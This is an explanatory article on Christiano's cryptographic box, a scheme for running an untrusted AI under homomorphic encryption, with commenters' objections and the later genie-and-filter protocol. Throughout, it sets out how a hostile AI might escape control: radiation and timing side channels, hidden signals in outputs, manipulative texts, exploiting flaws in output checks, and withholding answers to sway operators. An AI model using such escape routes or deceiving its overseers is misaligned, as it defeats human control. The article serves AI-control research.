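# Christiano's cryptographic box: running an untrusted AI under homomorphic encryption

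## The problem of holding a dangerous AI, and computing on encrypted data

Christiano's cryptographic box is a proposal for running an untrusted AI while keeping it from affecting anything outside its own computation. Paul Christiano described it in December 2010 in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, a post on LessWrong, an internet forum whose members were early to discuss the risks of advanced AI. The AI would run entirely in encrypted form, and its keepers would decrypt an output only if it passed an automatic test.

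In the vocabulary of the time, which the post uses, a friendly AI has goals that are safe for humanity, an unfriendly AI does not, and boxing means confining an AI by restricting every channel through which it can affect the world. Christiano imagines that someone presents the design of a self-improving AI, called Hal. Hal may be friendly, but nobody can prove it, and Christiano thinks it more likely that Hal is indifferent to people and would do enormous damage if simply told to build a friendly AI. Hal might also be clever enough to design the friendly AI that humans cannot. It is therefore tempting to give Hal a few hours and all the information it wants, and to look at the result only if a program can verify that it is a friendly AI, since the worst Hal could do seems to be to refuse.

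Removing the human reader removes the obvious danger, that Hal talks someone into releasing it, but Hal still has to run on a computer. A working computer gives off heat and electromagnetic radiation, and both depend on what it is computing. One commenter imagined an AI that works out which machine instructions radiate, uses them to tamper with a WiFi signal and gets onto another computer. Nobody knows whether that would work, and nobody can list every such trick that a much cleverer mind might find. When another commenter suggested an ordinary sandbox that wipes its memory afterwards, Christiano replied that he wanted a box about which no one could say "there will always be something you haven't thought of". He was drawn to cryptography because its security claims cover every efficient attack, including those nobody has invented yet.

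Christiano came to the question from theoretical computer science. In September 2010, MIT News' *First improvement of fundamental algorithm in 10 years* listed him as a "math undergrad" among five researchers who had found a faster way to compute how much traffic a network can carry. In the comments under his post, he called himself "a cryptographer not an AI researcher" and wrote that he had only recently started thinking about friendliness. He later added a note to the post saying that its core was a general way to quarantine dangerous code, whatever one then asked the code to do, rather than the friendliness test.

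### What encryption promises

In public-key encryption, a user generates two keys. She publishes the public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to her, and keeps the secret key, which she needs to decrypt it. Gentry (2010), in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*, compares the public key to a padlock that anyone can snap shut but only its owner can open.

Under the standard definition of security, an encryption scheme must keep an attacker from even telling which of two messages was encrypted. The attacker chooses the two messages, receives an encryption of one of them (a ciphertext), and guesses which it is. Blind guessing succeeds half the time. The scheme is secure if every efficient procedure succeeds with probability at most 1/2 + ε, where ε shrinks faster than 1/λᵏ for every constant k as the key length λ grows. A procedure is efficient if its running time grows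 at most polynomially in λ. Encryption therefore has to be random, because if each message had a single ciphertext, the attacker could encrypt both candidates and compare.

Cryptographers rely on a computational assumption to show that a public-key scheme meets this definition. They prove that anyone who broke the scheme could also solve some mathematical problem that looks hard, and they assume without proof that the problem is hard.

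Ordinarily, someone must decrypt a file before using it. In 1978, soon after the invention of the RSA cryptosystem, Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos suggested that it might be possible to compute on data without decrypting it. Several schemes allow only one kind of operation. *A very casual introduction to Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Green, 2012) gives the example of Paillier's scheme, which allows addition and suits elections. Voters publish encrypted zeros and ones, anyone can add them up, and the officials decrypt only the total. RSA and Elgamal allow multiplication. Other schemes allowed both operations, but only for calculations of limited depth. In 2009, Craig Gentry published the first scheme without such a limit, based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

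Such a scheme is called fully homomorphic encryption (FHE). Besides procedures for generating keys, encrypting and decrypting, it has a fourth, Evaluate, which takes any function f and encryptions of some data and returns an encryption of f applied to the data, using only the public key. Gentry also requires that the result be no bigger than a fresh ciphertext and no slower to decrypt, however complicated f is. Otherwise, Evaluate could just attach a description of f to the ciphertexts and leave the key holder to decrypt the data and run f herself, which in Christiano's setting would mean running Hal unencrypted.

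### A scheme small enough to do by hand

Gentry's 2010 article explains the idea with a simpler scheme that he devised with van Dijk, Halevi and Vaikuntanathan and that needs only whole numbers. The secret key is an odd number p. To encrypt a bit m, which is 0 or 1, choose random numbers r and q and compute

c = m + 2r + pq.

Decryption involves taking the remainder of c modulo p, which leaves m + 2r, and then reducing that modulo 2, which leaves m. The noise is m + 2r, and it must stay between −p/2 and p/2 because Gentry takes remainders in that range.

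Take p = 1001 and encrypt the bit 1 twice, once with r = 3 and q = 7 and once with r = 2 and q = 5.

| Ciphertext | Where it comes from | Remainder modulo 1001 | Decrypted bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7014 | 1 + 6 + 7007 | 7 | 1 |
| 5010 | 1 + 4 + 5005 | 5 | 1 |
| 12,024 | 7014 + 5010 | 12 | 0 |
| 35,140,140 | 7014 × 5010 | 35 | 1 |

Adding the ciphertexts computes the XOR of the two hidden bits (1 if exactly one of them is 1), and multiplying them computes the AND (1 if both are). Neither operation requires knowing the number 1001.

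In the scheme as described, only someone who knows p can encrypt. To make a public key, the owner publishes a list of encryptions of zero, and others encrypt a bit by adding it to a random selection from the list. For example, if 3005 and 4008 are on the list, someone can encrypt 1 as 1 + 3005 + 4008 = 7014, the first ciphertext above.

The noise protects the key. Given the exact multiples 7007 and 5005, Euclid's algorithm for greatest common divisors immediately finds the key, 1001. If the numbers are large enough, no one knows an efficient way to recover p from near-multiples alone. The numbers here are far too small to be secure, since the greatest common divisor of 7014 and 5010 is 1002, one away from the key. Gentry suggests λ bits for the noise, λ² for p and λ⁵ for q, so at λ = 100 a single encrypted bit would take about ten billion bits.

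Noise also limits how much computation is possible. The first multiplication combined noise of 7 and 5 into 35. Multiplying the last ciphertext in the table by itself raises the noise to 35² = 1225, past the limit of about 500. The remainder modulo 1001 is then 224, which is even, so the result decrypts to 0 although 1 AND 1 is 1. This error appears after only two multiplications in a row, and an AI would need astronomically many.

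Gentry's remedy, called bootstrapping, is to run the scheme's own decryption function under encryption. Decryption removes noise but requires the secret key. Because decryption is a function of a key and a ciphertext, a computer can evaluate it with both inputs encrypted. The owner supplies the secret key encrypted under a second key. The computer encrypts the noisy ciphertext again under that second key, then evaluates the decryption function. The result is the same bit encrypted under the second key, and its only noise comes from evaluating the decryption function. If this leaves room for at least one more gate, the computer can continue refreshing and computing indefinitely.

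The whole-number scheme narrowly fails that test because its decryption involves multiplying two long numbers. Gentry fixes this by publishing a hint, a long list of numbers among which a secret few add up to 1/p. The hint turns the multiplication into a short sum. This requires a second assumption, that nobody can pick out the secret few. The owner must also prepare a new key for every layer of the computation, unless it is safe to encrypt a secret key under its own public key. Gentry knew of no attack on his scheme that exploits a key encrypted this way, but wrote that this kind of safety is typically difficult to prove. In either case, a computer that runs a boxed AI holds an encrypted copy of the secret key.

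Later schemes kept the design but changed the arithmetic. In TFHE, a widely used one, a ciphertext is a linear equation with a small random error (Ajorian and Biçer, 2026). It consists of a list of random numbers **a** and a number b = ⟨**a**, **s**⟩ + Δm + e modulo q, where **s** is the secret key, e is the error and Δ is a factor large enough to keep the message m distinguishable from the error. TFHE's security assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve such equations for **s**, a problem known as learning with errors (LWE). Standard TFHE bootstraps at every gate. *Free-XOR TFHE via Lazy Bootstrapping* presents a faster version in which XOR is plain addition, as in the toy scheme, and bootstrapping happens only when the noise or the number of additions requires it.

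### From two gates to a whole program

XOR and AND are enough to run an AI. Modulo 2, the expression 1 + AB equals 0 when A and B are both 1, and 1 otherwise. This is the NAND gate, from which engineers can build any circuit. A program that runs for T steps becomes a circuit of roughly T log T gates.

When a program runs as a circuit on encrypted data, the computer cannot skip a branch, because it cannot read the bit b that decides which branch to take. It has to compute both results, x and y, and combine them as bx + (1 + b)y, which equals x if b is 1 and y if b is 0. Loops have to run for a number of rounds fixed in advance. This wastes computation, but it keeps the order of operations the same whatever the data.

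So far the function has been public and only the data secret, but in the box the dangerous part is the program. Several of the 2010 commenters thought this made the proposal unworkable. One insisted that Gentry's result covered an AI's inputs, not the AI itself. The commenter with the WiFi example had pictured Hal as ordinary machine code that handled encrypted files and could study its own instructions. A third did not see how a computer could execute operations that were hidden from it.

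Christiano's answer was that a program is data, because it can be the input to an interpreter. Suppose U is a public interpreter for some programming language, so that U(P, x) = P(x) for any program P and input x. To run Hal, one encrypts Hal's source code as P and the information Hal is to study as x, then evaluates U on them. The computer goes through the gates of U, which are the same for every program of that length, and Hal's instructions never exist on it in readable form. An onlooker learns how long the source code is and how many steps the operators have allotted to it. Gentry had already pointed out in his article that someone searching encrypted files in the cloud can encrypt the query as well. The objection was mistaken, though Christiano half admitted that his post had invited it by explaining so little.

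### Encrypted programs and obfuscated programs

The objection came from confusing homomorphic encryption with program obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that anyone can run it and read its outputs but cannot learn how it works. Anyone can run a homomorphically encrypted program too, but its output is ciphertext that only the holder of the secret key can decrypt. This is the property that matters for a box, because whoever ran an obfuscated Hal could still read its messages.

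The commenter who denied that one could encrypt the AI itself had cited a famous negative result from *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010; first presented in 2001). The paper considers the most natural standard for an obfuscator, the "virtual black box", which requires that whatever one can efficiently compute from the obfuscated code, one could also compute by feeding the program inputs and watching the outputs. It proves that no obfuscator meets this standard for all programs. The proof constructs programs whose original source one can quickly reconstruct from any working version, however scrambled, while someone who can only submit inputs learns next to nothing. This is possible because having a program's code lets a person give that code to another program as an input, which someone who can only query the program cannot do.

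None of this rules out homomorphic encryption. Barak and colleagues mention that a good obfuscator would make it possible, by letting someone publish an obfuscated program that decrypts two bits, combines them and encrypts the result. Their theorem undermined that approach, but Gentry found a different one. The theorem also doesn't rule out obfuscating particular programs or meeting a weaker standard. Barak and colleagues proposed one such standard, indistinguishability obfuscation, which requires only that the obfuscated versions of two equally long programs computing the same function look alike. According to Barhoush, Morimae and Movassagh (2026), in *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions*, cryptographers have since built it from well-founded assumptions, although a quantum computer would break one of them and no equally well-founded replacement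 exists.

Christiano was interested in obfuscation because an obfuscated program containing the secret key could decrypt approved outputs and nothing else, and the keepers could then destroy the key itself. He conceded that this was probably impossible on ordinary computers but hoped that quantum mechanics would make it possible. Barhoush and colleagues cite a proof that, if LWE is hard for quantum computers, no obfuscator can meet the black-box standard for all programs, even when the obfuscated program is a quantum state. The proof does not settle whether Christiano's idea is possible, because he needed to obfuscate only one special program.

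## The protocol, and why the machine should learn nothing

Christiano first describes his device as a cage containing Hal, the untrusted AI, and a tamper-proof "arbiter" that tests whether an AI is friendly. Hal may give the arbiter the code of one AI. If the code passes, the arbiter destroys Hal, replaces it with the new AI and lets the new AI send a single message out. *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* uses homomorphic encryption as the cage, and the procedure runs as follows.

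1. On a trusted machine, the operators generate a public key and a secret key. They keep the secret key away from the computer that will run Hal.
2. They encrypt Hal's source code and all the data Hal is to study, and copy only the ciphertexts and the public key to that computer.
3. The computer runs Hal under encryption for a number of steps fixed in advance, which produces a ciphertext of Hal's output.
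4. The operators delete Hal and keep only this output.
5. The computer runs the output check on it, also under encryption. The result is the ciphertext of a single bit.
6. The operators decrypt the bit. If it is 0, they delete the output unread and stop.
7. If it is 1, the computer runs the approved AI under encryption, and the operators decrypt only the message which that AI produces.

Hal cannot ask for more data while running, since a request would be an output, so the operators have to guess beforehand what it will need. When they see a 0, they cannot tell whether Hal refused, failed or ran out of time. If they only want the answer to a question, and a program can check it, they can skip the second AI and decrypt the answer itself.

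One commenter asked what would stop Hal from deleting the arbiter and installing a fake one. Christiano admitted that the cage was a slightly misleading picture. Hal passes a slip of paper to the arbiter, and by the time the arbiter reads it, Hal no longer exists. Hal can influence only what the slip decrypts to. A cleverly written slip might make the check return the wrong bit, which is a serious problem for whoever designs the check. But it cannot damage the computer that runs the check, because that computer handles only ciphertext.

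### The argument by contradiction

If Hal's encrypted run had a detectable effect on the world, anyone could run a ciphertext and tell from what happened whether it contained Hal or a harmless program of the same length. Secure encryption makes this impossible, so Hal's run has no detectable effect.

The standard definition of security turns this into arithmetic. Let the two messages in the attacker's guessing game be Hal and a program that counts to a billion, padded to Hal's length. The attacker runs the ciphertext and watches for some event, say a radio signal that nobody sent. If the event happens, the attacker guesses Hal, and otherwise the counter. If the event has probability p when Hal is running and q when the counter is running, the guess is right with probability

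½p + ½(1 − q) = ½ + (p − q)/2.

Security requires this to be at most ½ + ε, so p − q can be at most 2ε. With keys long enough to make ε equal to 2⁻⁴⁰, Hal could raise the event's probability by at most about two parts in a trillion. The counter also draws power and warms the room, but Hal's run does the same, and no efficient measurement can distinguish the two.

Since the attacker may choose any messages, the definition covers Hal however intelligent it is. If Hal could find a fast method of breaking the encryption, then a fast method exists, and the assumption behind the encryption was false before anyone switched Hal on. This applies to the objection of one commenter, who thought that a superintelligence would most likely break the encryption, given how often people break codes. Christiano wrote, "There is no opportunity for an AI to outthink me if I am right," after listing several ways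 in which he might be wrong, including a faulty proof and an attack faster than he had estimated.

*A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, a LessWrong post from July 2026, restates the argument using the example of an exploding computer. If the computer blew up because the hidden code was dangerous, bystanders would learn something about the code, which the encryption rules out.

The argument covers only effects that pass through the computer. The operators also know they are running Hal and not a counter, and this knowledge can influence them. One commenter imagined that Hal might create humanlike minds inside the box, which would die when the operators switched it off. Operators who suspected this would feel pressure to release Hal even if they had received no message from it. Christiano replied to a similar objection that running an AI in this way is no worse than having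 its code exist. This reply seems inadequate, because code that nobody runs contains no minds to rescue. Still, the pressure comes from what the operators believe about Hal, and no encryption scheme could remove it.

### What the argument takes for granted

In the argument by contradiction, the attacker is the laboratory and everything around it, including the air, the wiring, and the people and their instruments. The definition of security covers only efficient procedures, so the argument must assume that the physical world is no better at computing than an efficient computer. Because the world is quantum-mechanical, that computer must be a quantum computer. This premise is called the quantum extended Church–Turing thesis, which states that a quantum computer can simulate any physical process with at most a polynomial slowdown.

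This is a claim about physics, and people do look for exceptions. Aaronson's *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption* discusses a thought experiment by Leonard Susskind in which an observer jumps into a specially prepared black hole to see the answer to a computational problem just before she dies. Nothing like this is likely to happen in practice, but *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, an essay from October 2025, is right to make the possibility of such encryption "in real physics" a separate step of its argument. Christiano also listed unexpected laws of physics among the ways he could be wrong. He believed that Gentry's scheme would withstand quantum computers, though this was a conjecture.

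Christiano's story also has Hal arrive as a design that nobody has yet run, and the guarantee starts only when Hal runs under encryption. Developers now make AI systems by training. They start with a neural network with random parameters, run it on huge numbers of examples, and adjust the parameters after each batch. By the time the finished system can be encrypted, less capable versions of it have already run for months on unprotected machines.

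Current practice with encrypted language models does not address this. Kun explains in *Frequently Asked Questions about FHE* that engineers convert the internal operations of an already trained model into operations on encrypted data. If they retrain the model, they use unencrypted data, to find operations that run faster after conversion. Boxing such a model would restrict what it does from then on, but during training it could already have done any harm it could do through its hardware. Christiano's comparison with code that merely exists also fails here, because nobody can obtain the code of a trained AI without running the AI.

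The obvious fix is to encrypt the training. *FHE Can't Save Us*, an August 2024 LessWrong post arguing that the cost is prohibitive, describes a scheme in which the developers encrypt training, alignment and evaluation together and decrypt the model only if it meets criteria set in advance. Otherwise they delete it and learn only that it failed. This restores the premise, because a network is harmless while it is still random numbers, but it would make development very awkward. Engineers normally watch a model's error rate during training and step in when something goes wrong, but here every figure they decrypted would be an output of the untrusted system. They could instead train without encryption and encrypt only the later stages, but then safety would depend on their noticing in time that the model was becoming dangerous.

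### Leaks, pauses and the public key

Many real attacks on cryptography use side channels, which are unintended physical traces of a computation, such as its timing or radiation. A later commenter raised these as an objection to Christiano, along with Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws made public in January 2018 that let programs read memory they should not be able to access. The commenter asked how Christiano could know that his computer had no such flaw.

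Christiano answered that he did not need to know. In an ordinary side-channel attack, the leaking machine holds the secret. The computer running Hal holds only ciphertexts and public keys, which the definition of security already assumes the attacker has, so broadcasting its entire memory would not help the attacker.

| Stage | Readable secrets on the machine | What a leak could give away |
|---|---|---|
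| Generating keys | The secret key | Everything encrypted under it |
| Encrypting Hal | Hal's code and the random numbers used | Hal's code, and what its ciphertexts look like |
| Running Hal and the check | None | Nothing that an efficient observer can use |
| Decrypting | The secret key and the result | Everything encrypted under the key |

The same reasoning applies to hardware faults. In some memory chips, writing to one row of cells repeatedly can flip bits in the next row, and a hostile program can do this on purpose. Hal cannot, because the bits written to memory are ciphertext that Hal can neither predict nor choose. A fault could still spoil the computation, and an unlucky one could turn the check's 0 into a 1, so the operators should repeat the check on another machine.

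Leaks at the other stages are dangerous. Christiano's post describes how computations that use the secret key give off radiation, and sensor recordings of that radiation could end up in the data given to Hal. A powerful enough AI might reconstruct the key from them. The security definition would not apply in that case, because it does not cover messages that depend on the secret key. Christiano suggested handling the key on a quantum computer, which he thought could probably guarantee that nothing leaked. A simpler precaution would be to finish collecting Hal's data before generating the keys.

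The commenter who brought up Meltdown also proposed that Hal might signal in Morse code, using long computations, short computations and pauses. Christiano replied that nobody could give an encrypted program the ability to pause. The computer works through a fixed sequence of gates, and to stop when Hal wanted, it would have to read an encrypted bit. Programmers run into this restriction in practice. In LWN's *Google's fully homomorphic encryption package* (2021), a reader new to the subject describes being shocked to learn that Google's tool for converting C++ programs accepts only "data-independent" computations. In 2010 another commenter had imagined Hal spelling out a threat in its pattern of branches. Christiano answered that an onlooker could not even tell whether Hal had given up and was doing nothing.

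The running time has to be fixed in advance so that Hal can't signal through timing. If the operators tried to save money by stopping as soon as Hal finished, they would have to decrypt a "finished" bit at intervals, and Hal could choose when to set it. With a thousand intervals, that choice would carry about ten bits of information.

Someone else asked what would happen if Hal knew the public key. Hal could encrypt one message after another until it found one whose ciphertext looked meaningful, and so write readable signals into the computer's memory. This would work against textbook RSA, which always encrypts a message to the same ciphertext. In the whole-number scheme, the bit 1 became 7014 or 5010, depending on random numbers that the operators drew and Hal never sees. Hal can practise encryption inside the box, but only with different random numbers. Christiano recommended drawing the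 operators' numbers from a quantum source, or at least from a generator that does not leak.

The commenters who preferred an ordinary sandbox were more worried about human error. One trusted a system that denies access based on a single bit far more than any cryptosystem. Another noted that few people would review encryption software written for this one purpose. Christiano granted that proving a whole implementation correct was well beyond the tools of 2010. He added that most failures in practice come from the systems built around the cryptography, and that the one in his proposal would be very simple.

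A bug in a sandbox's interpreter may give the AI a way out. Under encryption, a buggy interpreter still only turns ciphertexts into other ciphertexts, so the bug may ruin the result without letting the AI out. Only the software that generates keys, encrypts and decrypts has to be flawless. Against an AI that could attack only software, a sandbox would probably still be the better choice, because it needs less computation and is easier to inspect. But checking the sandbox's code does not rule out effects through the hardware, which are why Christiano proposed using encryption.

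### Who holds the secret key

The protocol doesn't stop an operator from decrypting an output that failed the check. A commenter pointed out in 2010 that someone may get curious and look at a bad answer "just to see". The commenter thought the box needed a different kind of encryption, in which only outputs that meet a condition can be decrypted.

Christiano agreed that curiosity was a problem, though he noted that people with Hal's code could also just run it. His remedy was to replace the secret key with a "gimped" key, which he hoped to get from obfuscation. No existing cryptosystem offered one, but he was confident that capable people could work it out if the problem interested them.

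A safe restricted key must verify that a ciphertext came out of the agreed computation, as well as checking its contents. Suppose the key opened any ciphertext whose contents pass the check. Anyone can compute on ciphertexts, so an operator who already has one acceptable message could build a ciphertext that contains this message if the first bit of Hal's rejected output is 1, and zeros if it is 0. The key would open the ciphertext only if the bit is 1, so the operator would learn the bit. By repeating this for every bit, the operator could recover the whole output.

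In 2013 cryptographers proposed a construction with this feature as a candidate for indistinguishability obfuscation, the weaker standard that the impossibility theorem leaves open. Barak recalls in *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation* that when he and his co-authors suggested the notion in 2001, they did not know whether it was achievable or useful. In *Candidate Indistinguishability Obfuscation and Functional Encryption for all circuits*, Garg, Gentry and colleagues began with a method for obfuscating shallow circuits. To reach all circuits, they encrypted the program homomorphically and obfuscated only a short decryption routine, which decrypts a result only if it comes with a proof that it was computed correctly from the encrypted program.

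They then used obfuscation to build functional encryption, which suits the box even better. Under ordinary homomorphic encryption, the secret key decrypts everything. *Lower Bounds on Obfuscation from All-or-Nothing Encryption Primitives* (2017) contrasts such "all-or-nothing" schemes with functional encryption, where different keys can reveal different things about the same message. A key for a function f reveals only f(m) about a message m.

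For the box, m would be Hal's code and data. The function f would run Hal for the fixed time, apply the check, and return either the approved output or the word "rejected". The operators would make a key for f and destroy the master key. Using the key for f would then run Hal, and no remaining key would reveal a rejected output. The argument by contradiction also carries over in a slightly weaker form. If Hal's output fails the check, nobody can distinguish Hal's run from a run of a harmless program whose output also fails.

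Christiano later commented that indistinguishability obfuscation would have been the more natural tool for his purpose, though it was bound to be even less competitive than homomorphic encryption. Schneier (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, called its eventual construction an amazing theoretical result.

All these designs still rely on someone to create a master secret on a machine that does not leak and then destroy it, and outsiders have no good way to confirm that no copy survives. A more conventional safeguard is to divide the secret key among several custodians. *FHE Can't Save Us* suggests giving shares to n parties, such as representatives of different countries, so that any m of them can decrypt together and fewer cannot. The custodians never need to assemble the key. In the simplest case, two custodians jointly generate a public key whose secret key **s** is the sum of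 two random shares, **s**₁ and **s**₂. Decrypting a learning-with-errors ciphertext (**a**, b) means computing b − ⟨**a**, **s**⟩, so each custodian can contribute ⟨**a**, **s**ᵢ⟩, with a little fresh noise added, without revealing the share. A single curious operator then cannot decrypt anything alone. Enough custodians acting together could still decrypt a rejected output, so the arrangement is weaker than a key that cannot open one at all, but cryptographers already know how to build it with far fewer resources.

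In his reply about side channels, Christiano said he thinks the cryptography in the post is fine, but he no longer endorses the proposal or considers it interesting. The reply must date from 2018 or later, because it answers the comment about Meltdown and Spectre. On 30 April 2021, in *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on his alignment research, he described the post as mostly a side-observation from theoretical computer science that he had thought might amuse LessWrong's readers, and added that he was "not proud of it".

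## What may be let out: checking the output

Even if the encryption holds, the operators eventually decrypt something that Hal wrote or designed. When a commenter under *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* told Christiano that he was bound to have missed something, he answered, "The weak point of the scheme is the friendliness test, not the quarantine." He could hope to prove that the quarantine works, but for the test he assumed that researchers had already found a class of AIs whose friendliness a program can verify.

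### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and had argued for years that a friendly AI is much harder to build than an AI as such, thought this assumption made the plan nearly useless. In his view, the plan matters only if three things are true at the same time:

1. People can prove that a mind is friendly even if a hostile superintelligence built it.
2. People can build a hostile superintelligence.
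3. People cannot build a friendly AI directly.

He thought this combination was very unlikely. The proof techniques he had in mind would start with a fairly stupid AI, written by people with good intentions, and show that its goals survive a billion rounds of self-modification. Certifying a finished AI from an enemy would take considerably stronger techniques, and people who had those could presumably build a friendly AI without the enemy's help. Another commenter compared the plan to space suits for horses, which nobody built because by the time people could reach the moon, they could also build electric rovers.

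It is hard to imagine a civilisation that reaches the moon without electric vehicles, but a good reply to this comparison is that Yudkowsky himself feared people would learn to build an AI long before they understood friendliness. By his account, there may well be a time when people can build a hostile AI but not a friendly one. The dispute is about whether they could verify a friendly AI during that time. Christiano thought it very unlikely that a friendly AI would become possible first. He added that he and Yudkowsky could both be right, "and then we are in trouble".

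The argument for verification is that checking an answer is usually easier than finding one. One commenter imagined a system of equations whose every solution encodes a friendly AI. Humans might be unable to solve the equations, but anyone could check Hal's solution by plugging it in. Hal could also send a formal proof of friendliness along with the new AI, and a computer could check the proof line by line.

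Christiano argued that any theory able to prove even one AI friendly would have to provide a check of this kind, if only for programs of a very special form. Yudkowsky's approach would check for a proof that the new AI can be derived from a known friendly program by steps that each preserve friendliness. But this requires a friendly program to start from, which nobody has if people cannot build friendly AI. It would help only if people could build a friendly AI too weak to be useful and needed Hal to find the steps to a stronger one.

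Yudkowsky denied that verifying a proof of friendliness would be easier than producing it. When others pressed him for a reason, he wrote that he had tried to explain in a paragraph or two but gave up because the explanation was too long. The thread contains no argument for his claim, which goes against ordinary experience in mathematics.

The check also does not have to recognise every friendly AI. If it rejects a safe one, the operators have only wasted a run, so they can make it as strict as they like. Accepting an unsafe one could be fatal, and even a tiny error rate is too high, because Hal will search for the errors. Suppose a check wrongly accepts one unsafe program in 2⁶⁰, or about a billion billion. Nobody testing it on ordinary programs would ever see it fail. But there are 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ programs of a million bits. If nearly all are unsafe, about 2⁹⁹⁹'⁹⁴⁰ unsafe ones would pass, and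 Hal needs to find only one of them.

One commenter proposed running several different checks. If Hal has an even chance of getting past each of two checks, and the chances are independent, it gets past both only a quarter of the time. Someone else objected that nobody could know whether the chances are independent. This seems right for checks of friendliness, since two programmers with the same mistaken idea of friendliness will write checks with the same flaw. The proposal works better against software bugs. If two checks expect programming languages with incompatible grammars, a message that hijacks one will probably crash the other, and the crash serves as a warning.

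None of these replies explains how to state friendliness formally. As a sceptical commenter put it, "The problem isn't proving the theorems, it's choosing the axioms." A proof checker can confirm that an AI meets a definition, but Hal can exploit whatever the definition leaves out. Christiano granted that writing the definition might be as hard as the original problem.

Later proposals have not solved the problem of checking the output. *FHE Can't Save Us* suggests verifying the boxed AI against a formal safety specification and a model of the world, but someone would have to write both, and the post's guarantee holds only if the evaluator can judge alignment correctly. *A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* replaces the encryption but does not address how to check the output.

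### Answers a machine can check

Christiano's fallback was to ask Hal only questions that have a single answer a program can verify, and to decrypt the answer only if it passes. For example, the operators could ask for the prime factors of a large number, listed from smallest to largest. The program multiplies the factors together and tests that each is prime, and exactly one list passes. Hal can only give that list or withhold it, so it has one bit of influence.

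One commenter doubted that any check could withstand a superintelligence. Christiano replied that such a check is a short program that takes a fixed-length string of bits, and that programmers can already prove how such programs behave. His rule was never to use a check too complicated to verify.

Most interesting questions have many correct answers, however. If Hal can set k binary details of its answer either way and still pass the check, it can choose among 2ᵏ messages. In a proof, for example, Hal could rename variables, reorder steps or add a harmless detour. Forty such choices allow about a trillion versions. Suppose that only one version in a billion would do harm, perhaps by hiding a message that manipulates its readers. A version picked at random would almost certainly be safe, but Hal could pick from about 1,100 harmful ones. These would all pass the check because they are correct.

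A commenter wanted to let much more output through and suggested that the AI write a textbook on friendliness, with exercises, so that people could build a friendly AI and understand every step. To disrupt any manipulation in the text, one generation of researchers would learn from the book and write a new one for the next. Christiano was still afraid of this because, he wrote, a book that could take over its reader's mind could also make the reader write another book that did the same.

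Hal may also refuse to answer. One commenter compared Hal to an inventor who stalls with impressive prototypes when a dictator orders him to build a superweapon. Hal cannot show anyone a prototype, but it may gain from silence. If the operators get no answer, they may try again with a similar AI and more computing power, which would give Hal's goals another chance.

### The genie and the filter

On 20 December 2010, Christiano posted *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, which tries to deal with both refusal and free choice. He describes a genie that is far more intelligent than all human scientists and engineers combined and wants to destroy civilisation. It is trapped in a bottle and can speak only through a filter the bottle's owner controls. The owner can destroy the genie or release it into another world, from which it cannot affect this one. The genie cares about its release more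 than anything else, and the owner can summon as many genies as he likes.

The owner might ask for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still open in 2010. If the filter let every valid proof through, the genie could choose a harmful one. Christiano worried about proofs that encode threats, and about a program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies but is also a destructive AI. His filter therefore outputs only "yes" if the genie has submitted a valid proof, and "no" otherwise. It accepts submissions for a fixed time, such as ten minutes, and always reports exactly when that time ends, so that the genie cannot signal through timing. The owner releases the genie after a yes and destroys it after a no, even if no proof exists.

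A genie cannot get a false yes past the filter, because the filter checks the proof. It can deceive the owner only by withholding a proof it has found, but the owner destroys a genie that submits no proof. A genie that puts its own release first should therefore submit a proof whenever it can.

The owner can recover a whole proof from these yes-or-no answers. He asks one genie for a one-bit proof, another for a two-bit proof, and so on until he gets a yes. He then asks for a proof of that length beginning with 0. If the answer is no, the proof must begin with 1. He finds each remaining bit the same way.

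Suppose the valid proofs are 011, 101 and 110. The questions about length get the answers no, no and yes. A genie then produces a proof beginning with 0 when asked, so the first bit is 0. No genie can produce one beginning with 00, so the second bit is 1, and none can produce 010, so the third bit is also 1. The owner has found 011 because it is the first valid proof in numerical order, not because a genie selected it.

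This took six questions for three bits, or two per bit. At that rate, a proof of a trillion bits would take two trillion questions, or about 38 million years at ten minutes per question. Christiano therefore offers a shortcut that needs only about 80 questions.

The owner uses the first 40 questions to find the proof's length. The owner first asks whether a genie can find a proof of at most half a trillion bits, and each answer halves the remaining range. Since 2⁴⁰ is slightly more than a trillion, 40 halvings are enough.

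There may still be many valid proofs of that length, so the owner adds random constraints, each of which rules out half of all possible bit strings. For example, he can pick positions at random and require an even number of ones among them. With k constraints, about N/2ᵏ of N valid proofs remain, so 20 constraints reduce a million proofs to about one.

The owner doesn't know N, but there are only 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so he never needs many more than a trillion constraints for a proof of a trillion bits. He uses another 40 questions, again halving the range each time, to find the largest number of constraints that some proof still satisfies. Finally, he asks a genie for the proof itself. If he chooses the constraints carefully, only one proof can pass, so the genie has no choice about what to send. At ten minutes a question, the search takes a little over 13 hours.

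This stops the genie from choosing a harmful answer, but the answer could still be harmful by chance. In Christiano's example, almost all cures for cancer might also wipe out humanity, in which case a randomly selected cure probably would too.

Some commenters criticized the filter instead, and one argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes every filter for complex messages hackable. This confuses finding proofs with checking them. Gödel showed that some statements have neither a proof nor a disproof in a given system, but checking a proof only requires determining whether it follows the rules. Gödel's own argument depends on this check being mechanical.

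Bugs are a more serious worry. One commenter estimated that very good software has one error per million lines, then raised the estimate to one per 10,000 after seeing some evidence. A proof checker can be short enough for that error rate to be tolerable, and Christiano noted that a provably secure one already existed for problems like the Riemann hypothesis.

### Why the genies can cheat

To use the scheme, someone has to build an AI that behaves like the genie. Christiano suggested an AI whose only goal is for the universe to press a reward button before a punishment button. He thought this would be much easier to build than a friendly AI because the goal is simple. A commenter replied that the hardest part of friendly AI may be keeping any goal intact while the AI rewrites itself. If so, the builders would have to solve much of the friendly AI problem before they could use the genies to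 solve it.

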